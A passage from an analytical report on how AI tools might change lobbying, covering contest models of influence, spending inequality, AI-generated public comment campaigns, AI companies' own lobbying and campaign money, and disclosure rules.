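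Asking officials what they need may be a more promising kind of tailoring. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that matches researchers with congressional offices and responds to the offices' requests. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help. A later randomised trial found that the programme affected the use of research in legislation. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't separate the benefit of tailored information from the benefit of getting to know a helpful researcher.

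Lobbyists could test tailoring more easily than the choice of targets, because they could still contact every official they wanted to. They could randomly assign half the officials to get the best general case for a bill and the other half to get a version written for them. Researchers would then compare how many in each group cosponsored the bill.

Tailoring is hard to test on officials mainly because there are so few of them. If 30 percent of legislators would cosponsor a bill after getting the general version of a message, an experiment with 7,000 state legislators would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 3 percentage points between the general and tailored versions. That difference is seven times what personalising added in the British experiments.

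## Who gains when every side can use the tools?

If AI makes lobbying even slightly more effective, rival lobbies will all have a reason to use it. That could widen the gap between rich and poor groups, depending partly on whether a lobby is trying to outdo a rival lobby or to outweigh the influence of an official's party, voters and convictions.

### A simple contest

Suppose a rich group and a poor group lobby on opposite sides of an issue, and each group's share of influence equals its share of the total effort.

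share of influence = own effective effort ÷ everyone's effective effort

Effective effort is spending multiplied by how much each dollar achieves. The rich group spends 9 and the poor group spends 1. The table shows what happens if an AI tool doubles what a dollar achieves.

| Who uses the tool | Rich group's effort | Poor group's effort | Rich group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 1 | 90% |
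| Both | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Only the rich group | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Only the poor group | 9 | 2 | 82% |

If both groups use the tool, they end up where they started, except that both have paid for it. But neither can safely go without it. If only the rich group had it, the poor group's share would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

This differs from the earlier example, in which giving the same software to a company with 40 meetings and a charity with four doubled the company's advantage. The results differ because each meeting in that example moved the bill by a fixed amount whatever the other side did, while in the contest one group's gain is always the other's loss.

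Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that party leaders, voters and the official's own convictions count for 90 units of effort. The rich group then has 9 percent of the influence and the poor group 1 percent. If the tool doubles both groups' efforts, their shares rise to 16.4 and 1.8 percent, and the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 14.5. Both groups gain at the expense of the other influences, but the rich group gains nine times as much.

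Doubling may also be the wrong assumption. If the tool instead did a fixed amount of research, worth 2 units to any group, the efforts would be 11 and 3, and the rich group's share in the original contest would fall to 79 percent. People who expect AI targeting to spread power assume something like this, because they think large firms already have the research that the tools provide.

### Data, relationships and missing opponents

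The contest also assumes that the tool works equally well for everyone, but a firm with private meeting notes might benefit more from it than a newcomer. If the tool tripled the rich group's effort and doubled the poor group's, the rich group's share would rise to 93 percent.

Relationships matter in a similar way. If no office will meet the poor group, its effective effort is zero, and doubling zero doesn't help.

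A group that faces no opponent has all the influence in this contest, with or without software. A group pushing one of the obscure amendments that Sanders and Schneier worry about would be in this position, because nobody who would object knows about the amendment. Software that warns small groups about such amendments could therefore help them more than software that improves their arguments. If a warning brings the poor group into a contest it would otherwise have missed, the rich group's share of influence falls from 100 percent to 90. The rich group would lose only 8 points if the poor group were already competing and doubled its effort.

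### How unequal lobbying is

Organisations outside the top 50 account for most federal lobbying spending. The 50 that spent the most in 2025 reported $940.1 million between them, according to Legis1, which ranks lobbies by their disclosure filings. The largest spent $71.2 million and the fiftieth $10.8 million. The 50 together account for roughly 18 percent of Bloomberg Government's $5.3 billion total. This share is approximate because a client and its lobbying firm may both report the same spending, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains.

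The imbalance is much clearer when we compare types of organisation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that 98 of the 100 organisations with the most lobbyists working on federal taxes in 2024 represented corporate interests. The US Chamber of Commerce alone sent 99 lobbyists. New America's *There Wasn’t Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* gives an older estimate for lobbying in general, from when corporations spent about $2.6 billion a year. Large corporations and their associations then spent $34 for every dollar spent by unions and public interest groups.

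At 34 to 1, business would have 97 percent of the influence in the contest. A tool that doubled the effectiveness of only unions and public interest groups would reduce that share to 94 percent. But these figures exaggerate the imbalance on a typical issue, because businesses often lobby against each other. Retailers and banks may both spend heavily on a bill about card fees, and a consumer group can join whichever side suits it.

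Campaign money adds to the advantage of the largest lobbies. Schneier and Sanders imagined software that would advise clients on whom to lobby and where to donate, but few organisations do both. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) examined federal records from 1998 to 2018. About 34,000 organisations lobbied without giving campaign money through a political action committee (PAC), and only 3,427, or 6.3 percent of organisations in the data, did both. However, organisations with PACs paid for about three-quarters of all lobbying. They spent an average of about $403,000 a year on it, compared with $64,000 for those that only lobbied.

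Most groups apparently think they can lobby without donating, which is encouraging for small ones. But a tool that coordinated meetings with donations would mainly serve a few thousand big spenders. More groups may both lobby and donate than Furnas and colleagues found, because they did not count donations that lobbyists and employees made as individuals.

### How often money wins

The side with more money often loses. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. They also found that differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the side with more lobbyists, more PAC donations and bigger budgets won only half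 the time.

This could mean that money buys little influence, or that the two sides usually had similar resources. According to Miller-McCune's *K Street and the Status Quo* (2010), advocates on both sides tended to form diverse coalitions, which more or less equalised their resources. If most contests were almost evenly matched, the slightly richer side would win only a little more than half of them even if money mattered a lot. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if one side had nine times the resources of the other.

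Existing policy may also favour the rich. A company that won a tax break 20 years ago can keep it by preventing change, and most campaigns for change fail. Baumgartner told Endeavors that the political system is biased towards the wealthy, even though the richer side in a given dispute often loses. On 17 of the 98 issues, nobody opposed the side seeking change.

Money also lets groups keep lobbying for longer. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that policy had changed on significantly more of the 98 issues after four years than after two. A charity with a one-year grant may run out of money just before it gets a chance to influence policy. Cheap software could help by monitoring for that chance while the charity's staff work on something else.

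Wealthy groups can also lobby in more places. Gause and Lorenz (2024), in *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints*, analysed over a million federal lobbying disclosures from 2008 to 2016. Groups with many lobbyists on an issue often lobbied both Congress and the executive branch, while those with few tended to pick whichever branch their allies controlled. Gause and Lorenz note that wealthy groups can win more often overall without having better odds on each issue.

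For example, a rich group that wins half of 40 contests has 20 victories, while a poor group that wins half of four has two. If software halved the cost of each contest, the rich group could enter 80 and the poor group eight. If both still won half, the gap would grow from 18 victories to 36. The poor group would start to catch up only if the rich one ran out of issues worth contesting.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the 10 industries that lobbied most with public opinion on over 2,000 policy questions. The groups' and industries' positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). Both this finding and Baumgartner's can be true, because Baumgartner's team compared lobbies with each other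 rather than with the public. Together, the findings resemble the version of the contest in which lobbies can cancel each other out and still gain at voters' expense.

The answer also depends on how researchers define influence. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy. They measured influence by whether participants got the policies they wanted, how influential participants considered themselves, and how influential others considered them. Money predicted all three measures, but the relationship was positive for only some of them. Anyone claiming that AI has increased a lobby's influence would need to specify which measure they mean.

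### Counter-lobbying

Counter-lobbying means lobbying an official because a rival group is lobbying them. In *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued that this is why groups lobby legislators who already agree with them. In their theory, a group doesn't need to lobby a friendly legislator unless its opponents are trying to change her mind. Their test of the theory on lobbying over Robert Bork's failed 1987 Supreme Court nomination supported it. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory offers a different reason for lobbying allies, and both reasons can apply to the same bill.

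Counter-lobbying could cancel out much of what either side gains from targeting software. Suppose a visit from a bill's supporters would raise an undecided member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 65 percent, and a visit from its opponents would lower it by the same 15 points. If both sides use similar software on similar data, both will probably find her, and her chance of voting yes will return to 50 percent. She will also receive twice as many requests for meetings, and may start turning more of them down.

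Rich groups can counter-lobby more thoroughly than poor ones. If one group can afford 90 lobbying visits and its opponent can afford 10, the richer group can respond to all 10 and still make 80 visits that go unanswered.

To respond in time, a group also has to know whom its rival is approaching. Federal disclosure reports come too late and don't name individual members of Congress. Friendly staff may tell a group, but usually through lobbyists they know. Software that predicted a rival's targets could give outsiders some of the same warning.

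### Letters that cost almost nothing

Mass letter-writing is a good test of the hope that AI will spread power, because sending a letter doesn't require a lobbyist or an appointment. Even before modern language models, one person could generate about as many comments as an organised campaign. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported it generated 7 million with a script. But only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to detect.

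Language models can avoid this problem by making every letter different. In a 2020 experiment described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others. Legislators replied to 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

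The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's letters did about 4 points worse. Some contained obvious mistakes, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models would rarely make this kind of mistake, so the gap has probably shrunk or disappeared. However, a reply doesn't show that the letter influenced anyone. The experiment also sent each legislator only about five emails, so we can infer little from it about what happens when an office gets thousands.

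In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and encouraged sales of electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. A company called CiviClick delivered the emails for Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, and early coverage, including Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, described the emails as AI-generated.

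Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The executive told a trade magazine that the company had contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, all the emails could have come from about 4 percent of those people. But when the regulator's staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they knew about the emails, only five replied, and three of the five knew nothing about them. Those replies are enough to show that something went wrong, but far too few to estimate how many emails were fake. In March 2026, California lawmakers urged the state's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

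Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he has a commercial interest in that claim. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to challenge penalties on gas appliances in court. Nobody can tell from this one vote what the emails contributed.

Far fewer letters may be enough to get attention. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent regulators at least 85 letters about a rule phasing out gas water heaters. Its client was the Bay Area Council, a business group. The regulator's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against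 the rule. The council did not answer questions about how it used the money, so the payment doesn't show that Chevron paid for the letters.

Officials elsewhere have had similar problems. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Officials in Ohio and other states have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

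In both California cases, a professional firm ran a campaign that served an established industry. The reported cases don't support the hope that cheap letters mainly help small groups. But reporters look for fake comments and corporate money, so a tenants' association that used a chatbot to write 50 honest letters wouldn't make the news. The reported cases show that wealthy interests can use cheap letters too, but they don't show who uses them most.

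### Do flooded offices fall back on people they know?

Officials have long used letters to judge what constituents care about, partly because writing one took some effort. The Brennan Center warns that generative AI makes it easy to produce unique messages from people who don't exist. If an office receives 100 genuine letters and 900 fakes that look the same, an aide with time to read ten will see one genuine letter on average. The aide doesn't need to check that a lobbyist they have known for years is real. That advantage would fit Hirsch, Kang and colleagues' theory that busy politicians rely on lobbyists they trust.

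If offices respond in this way, mass-produced letters could concentrate power. A small group's genuine letters would lose influence along with the fakes, while established lobbyists would keep their meetings. But nobody appears to have measured whether offices that receive too many letters do this, and they have other options. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators could pay less attention to the volume of mail and rely more on district polls and town meetings. A group with many real members would do well at a town meeting, even if it couldn't afford a lobbyist.

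Some agencies are also considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a system could block a comment from a resident who used a chatbot to improve her English, while letting through a fake letter that a person wrote. Southern California's regulator is considering a secure portal for comments instead. If the portal confirmed that each sender was real and had agreed to the message, it would protect genuine letters however people wrote them. But it would also make commenting more work, which might deter residents more than professional campaigners.

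Legislators, too, can use AI to handle the extra mail. In experiments described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, AI helped produce more personal replies, which increased constituents' trust. An office that could read and answer every letter would have less reason to ignore any, but it would still need to know which came from real people.

Researchers could use Chile's public records of lobbying meetings to test whether legislators who receive a surge of messages rely more on lobbyists they already know. They would need to know which deputies received a surge about a bill, then check whether a smaller share of those deputies' meetings were with groups they had never met before.

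## Lobbying over the regulation of AI

Lobbying over AI regulation may differ from lobbying in other industries. The companies that AI rules would regulate also build the models that targeting software runs on. They know more about their systems than officials do, and a few people in the executive branch make some of the biggest decisions about those systems. Each of these factors could give an AI company more influence than a bank or an oil company would get for the same money, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

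### How many people lobby on AI

In *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for any mention of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period.

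The count includes anyone who reported one of these subjects even once during the year, so a tax lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single report counts as much as someone who worked only on AI. It also misses some people, because a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may well have been working on data centres, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so the study also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the rest. Most of the lobbying came from outside the software industry, in fields such as health care, media, finance and defence. Corporate clients don't necessarily oppose regulation. Music and copyright groups, for example, lobby for protection from AI companies,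 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending has grown quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million, its highest total so far, while Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent the most that quarter, at $5.99 million, and its $5.9 million in the next quarter was again the highest in Big Tech (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog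 group Project On Government Oversight, describes a third-quarter spike in AI companies' lobbying and links its timing to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

These company totals cover every subject, including child safety and privacy in Meta's case. Estimates for AI alone are harder to compare. Bloomberg Government put lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million for 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports a later Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. This implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record at the end of that year. The two analyses evidently counted different things, so the difference between $37 million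 and $53 million does not measure three months' growth.

Congress has passed no major AI law, and Tanglis and O'Grady believe this lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." But Congress passes few major laws on anything, and a count of lobbyists can't show what Congress would have passed without them. The industry has also lost in Congress. In 2025, allies of President Trump added a provision to a large budget bill that would have barred enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Major AI companies wanted a federal standard in place of state laws, but lawmakers removed the provision at the last minute, Bloomberg Government reports.

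### Do AI companies have better tools than their critics?

An AI company's staff can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. If the model were much better at judging which officials could be persuaded, nobody could match the company's lobbyists for weeks or months.

However, the critics already have good tools. A congressional employee built Caucus Pulse largely with Claude, and the free platform MyCapitol.ai also runs on Claude, so a group that wants strict rules for Anthropic can use Anthropic's own model to profile legislators. Cost is unlikely to stop them. If having a model read everything a member of Congress had said in public cost $20, covering all 535 members would cost $10,700, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

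A more advanced model would also not solve the hardest part of targeting, which is estimating how persuadable each legislator is, because AI companies have as few legislators to experiment on as everyone else. It might write more persuasive messages, but in British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, ten times more computing power increased persuasion by only 1.59 percentage points.

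AI companies could have one kind of data that their critics can't buy. Legislative aides may use the companies' chatbots to summarise bills or prepare questions, and these conversations could reveal a legislator's concerns about a bill long before the legislator states them publicly. Using the conversations for lobbying would be a serious abuse. The risk is hypothetical, but it doesn't arise when, for example, a chemical company lobbies over its own regulation.

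For now, large AI companies seem to gain more of an advantage from their number of lobbyists than from these tools. Fortune counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. A small group with the same software would still need people to meet with policymakers.

### What companies know and officials don't

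AI companies have a stronger advantage in expertise. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, which safeguards failed in testing and how much the tests cost. Officials need this information to write workable rules, because a rule requiring a test that nobody knows how to run would not protect anyone. Industry lobbying can therefore improve regulation, which is consistent with Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbyists as suppliers of policy information.

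A company can be selective about the information it gives policymakers. If it ran ten safety tests and passed eight, its lobbyist could brief a senator on only those eight without making a false statement. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes lobbyists gaining an edge by presenting their contact with officials as education, which is easy when the officials have a lot to learn.

Outside experts could correct a one-sided briefing, but many depend on AI companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite research arguing that a few companies control so much of the data, computing power and funding that independent work on AI has become difficult. They also cite a study in which 67 percent of the people the New York Times quoted were from commercial technology companies and 6 percent were from civil society. Government testers may also have to rely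 on the companies' goodwill. According to The Good Lobby's *Anthropic Is Profiling the Activists Trying to Stop AI* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release.

Drug companies also know more about their products than regulators do, but they have to hand over trial results before they can sell a drug. Governments tightened these rules in the 1960s, after thalidomide caused birth defects and deaths. AI companies' information advantage is therefore partly a result of current law, and legislators could reduce it by requiring developers to disclose their test results.

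Some information that lobbyists would leave out of a briefing also becomes public without a law requiring its disclosure. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, said publicly that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

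### A few officials and a model release

In December 2025, after Congress refused to block state AI laws, the president signed an executive order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his administration's policy. The order is weaker than the provision that failed in Congress, because the department has to win in court and a later president can reverse it, but it did not require a vote in either chamber.

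Government testing of new models has also given a few officials a great deal of power. In June 2026, another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these decisions and treats the result as licensing in practice.

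Suppose one official can decide alone whether to delay a company's AI model. To use invented numbers, the company has an 80 percent chance of getting a hearing, and a hearing would raise the chance of a prompt release by 5 percentage points.

value of the contact = 80% × 5 points × 100% = 4 points

That is more than twice the 1.8 points gained by calling the friendly committee chair in the earlier example. If a delay would cost the company $50 million, the contact is worth $2 million, more than Anthropic spent on all its federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

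Targeting software would add little for a company whose model the government has blocked, because the company already knows which officials to call. The software is most useful for searching hundreds of legislators for the few worth approaching. A detailed profile of an official might still help the company decide what to say or learn whose advice that official trusts.

Outsiders, by contrast, may not know there is anything to lobby about. A safety group that wanted a model held back for longer would have to learn of the review in time and find out who was in charge of it. In the simple contest between lobbies, a group whose opponents do not lobby has all the influence. The administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

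Anthropic's lobbyists met White House and Commerce Department officials during the second quarter, according to Axios. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the meetings helped bring the models back. The officials might have changed their minds after hearing from the company, the company might have fixed whatever worried them, or the review might have ended. The government's decisions may also have caused the growth in lobbying, rather than the reverse, since officials delayed OpenAI's product during the company's record lobbying quarter.

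The episode does not fit regulatory capture well, because the government acted against a company whose lobbying was growing fast. Officials with this much discretion can hurt a company as easily as help it, which gives companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. The public has little means of checking how companies do this.

Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the markets that supply it. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a former FERC chairman's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, in negotiations at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. This work doesn't appear in federal lobbying data.

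### What studies of capture can show

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the AI industry influences its regulators. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers discuss and how they frame them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

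Interviews like these can reveal methods that never reach the news, because some of the experts will have seen them used. But the figures show how many experts mentioned a method, not how often companies used it. The seventeen experts may also share assumptions, especially if they read each other's work and talk to each other.

Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports instead. They first used earlier research and media coverage to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They then read 100 news articles and marked every passage that described one of the mechanisms. They used the first 25 articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to measure how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaking or stretching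 the law on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The most often reported argument in defence of the industry was that regulation stifles innovation.

Journalists have reported a wide variety of lobbying methods, often several in the same story, but a sample of articles can't show how common each method is. A chief executive's conference speech against red tape will be in the news, while a private meeting with a regulator probably won't be, so the sample will contain too many speeches and too few meetings. Reuters also reports what is new or contentious, so there might be no article if officials listened to a company and then ignored it.

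An instance of a mechanism also does not show that the mechanism worked. If a company tells a regulator that a rule would harm innovation and the regulator then weakens the rule, the company may have persuaded the regulator, or the regulator may already have had the same doubts. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, yet they urge the public and policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They may be right, but that claim needs more support than their count provides.

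Researchers also disagree about which outcome would count as capture. Public Citizen sees it in the absence of federal rules. In the opinion column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) sees a danger in the rules themselves and argues that big business has no need to capture regulations it created. A safety test costing $10 million would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Both complaints may be justified in particular cases, but if a company's support for a rule and its opposition to one can each count as capture, the term explains very little. A critic has to specify what the rule would have looked like if officials had served the public, and then show that the company's influence changed it.

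Despite their different methods, both studies found influence over the terms of debate more often than any other kind of influence. If this finding is accurate, choosing and persuading individual officials may be a fairly small part of the industry's influence. A senator who already sees AI policy as a race against China may reach the industry's preferred position without hearing from a lobbyist.

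### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would hold office. They gave mostly to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't reveal their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at over $180 million before the midterms. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

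The money supported different policies. By February 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, had $125 million, according to Moore. Meta-backed super PACs had $65 million, and an Anthropic-backed group that supports more safeguards had $20 million. These sums already add up to $210 million, so Campaign Legal Center's later total probably leaves out some donors or pledges that Moore included.

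In the simple contest, where influence depends only on each side's share of the money, Leading the Future would have about 86 percent of the influence against the Anthropic-backed group alone. The contest leaves out candidates' other donors and voters' own views. Opposition to data centres, for example, has become an election issue in both parties, and hundreds of local groups have formed to fight the centres (Boguslaw, 2026).

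The totals measure donations rather than their effect. Terpstra (2026), in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, put the amount going into races at tens of millions in late September, which suggests that much of the money was still in reserve five weeks before the vote. Win rates would be a poor guide to the money's effect, as they are for lobbyists, because a super PAC can back candidates who would have won anyway. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the races these groups entered with similar races they left alone, and then see how the winners vote on AI bills.

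Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, argues that this kind of spending can decide whether a new officeholder supports a proposal that corporations oppose. It says AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to avoid strict regulation.

Such spending might also influence members who are not its targets. For example, a congresswoman who won by two points and is unsure about an AI safety bill may be much more open to the industry's arguments when she next meets its lobbyists if she has seen a colleague in another district lose after a barrage of attack ads. Software that combined members' electoral margins with their statements on AI could show a donor which members were most likely to feel threatened, and nearly all the data it would need is public.

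### Did Anthropic profile its critics?

In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (The American Prospect, September 2026), Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to track people who oppose rapid AI development. His main evidence was a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers.

In the interview, one manager described an executive's visit to a large city where activists planned a protest. About an hour before the protest would have caught the executive, Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, warned that the organisers had moved it forward. Anthropic planned another route and took the executive into the hotel by a service entrance. The job advertisement offered between $180,000 and $230,000 for a specialist to investigate threats, and listed "activism" alongside terrorism,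 crime and hostile governments.

Anthropic also tracks individuals. It told The Wall Street Journal in July that it used a "person-of-interest process" to follow concerning behaviour over time and notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. It has reported people to the police, including a man who told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights." The man later said he was joking. Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy.

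The company didn't respond to the Prospect's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), an article on a Turkish website, says that the company rejects the claims.

Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime", a term from science fiction. The security manager's own words were "proactive and predictive and preventative", which could describe the aims of most corporate security departments. The threats are also real. The Good Lobby, which criticises the monitoring, notes that someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, and that a man got into Anthropic's lobby and warned that an executive was going to be killed. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor who had some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it ignored a threat that was later carried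 out, but who expected AI companies to report too many people as public hostility to them grew.

Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests near its executives and follows some individuals it considers threatening, but not how many peaceful campaigners, if any, the company has files on. The article doesn't describe profiles of legislators, regulators or their staff, or connect the security team to Anthropic's lobbying. Predicting when a protest will start is also very different from predicting whether a senator will change her mind.

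The monitoring could still affect lobbying indirectly. Campaigners who think a company is watching them may be less willing to organise or testify, in which case officials would hear less from their side.

Officials themselves may be customers for this kind of intelligence. In his August article, Boguslaw describes a March 2025 email in which RANE Network, a corporate intelligence firm, offered FERC a report on growing hostility to the technology industry. The proposed topics included the role of conspiracy theories in that hostility and how technology companies could protect themselves. Boguslaw doesn't report that FERC bought it. If regulators relied on such reports, they might see a group that objects to a data centre as a security problem when it was only trying to lobby them.

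### Companies and critics on both sides

AI companies compete in politics as well as in business. Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 focused on export controls and safety standards, while OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026, many of them small start-ups that wanted their own say. In New York, where legislators wanted safeguards on AI, several large technology companies have increased their AI lobbying since 2023, and Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025)).

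Disagreements between AI developers help officials, because a legislator who hears from one developer that a safety test is impossible can ask another that already runs it. Safety groups, unions and copyright owners also lobby, and can point out what a company's briefing omitted.

Rival AI companies limit each other's influence only on questions where they disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which has lobbied the White House on data centres. When the whole industry wants the same thing, such as cheaper electricity or faster building permits, the only opposition may come from a few residents' groups. Anthropic's money also helps safety campaigners oppose other companies, but it gives them a reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

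### Has anyone mapped persuadable officials on AI policy?

A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries built Caucus Pulse, a program that tracked House Democrats and gave advice on AI policy. It comes closest to a case of a lobby using AI to find persuadable policymakers on AI regulation, but the staffer didn't work for a lobby, and the program didn't estimate which members were persuadable. The GoLaxy files profile members of Congress, but not for their views on AI regulation.

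None of the studies and news reports on AI lobbying described above identifies a company or campaign group that used AI to work out which officials it could win over on AI policy. This is only weak evidence that nobody has. Quorum, Legisletter and others sell profiling software to lobbyists, and at least one of the 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025 probably used it for that work. Lobbyists don't have to disclose such use, because federal disclosure forms don't require them to explain how they chose whom to approach.

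## What lobbying disclosure rules reveal

How much the public can see of a targeted lobbying campaign depends on the country and, in the United States, on whether the client is a foreign government. In a hypothetical campaign, a company wants to change one provision of a bill. It pays $12,000 for a software-generated ranking of the 40 members of the House who seem most open to its case. Its own lobbyists visit 12 of them, which costs $30,000 in pay and overheads. It also spends $100,000 on media fees for advertisements in five of those members' districts, urging residents to call their representative.

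### An American company

A company has to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. A lobbying firm has to register if it expects more than $3,500 a quarter from the client.

The company's quarterly report would list its lobbyists, the provision they lobbied on and the chamber they contacted, the House of Representatives, but not the 12 members they visited, the 28 they didn't visit or the five districts. If the visits took place in early January, the report would be due on 20 April, possibly after the vote.

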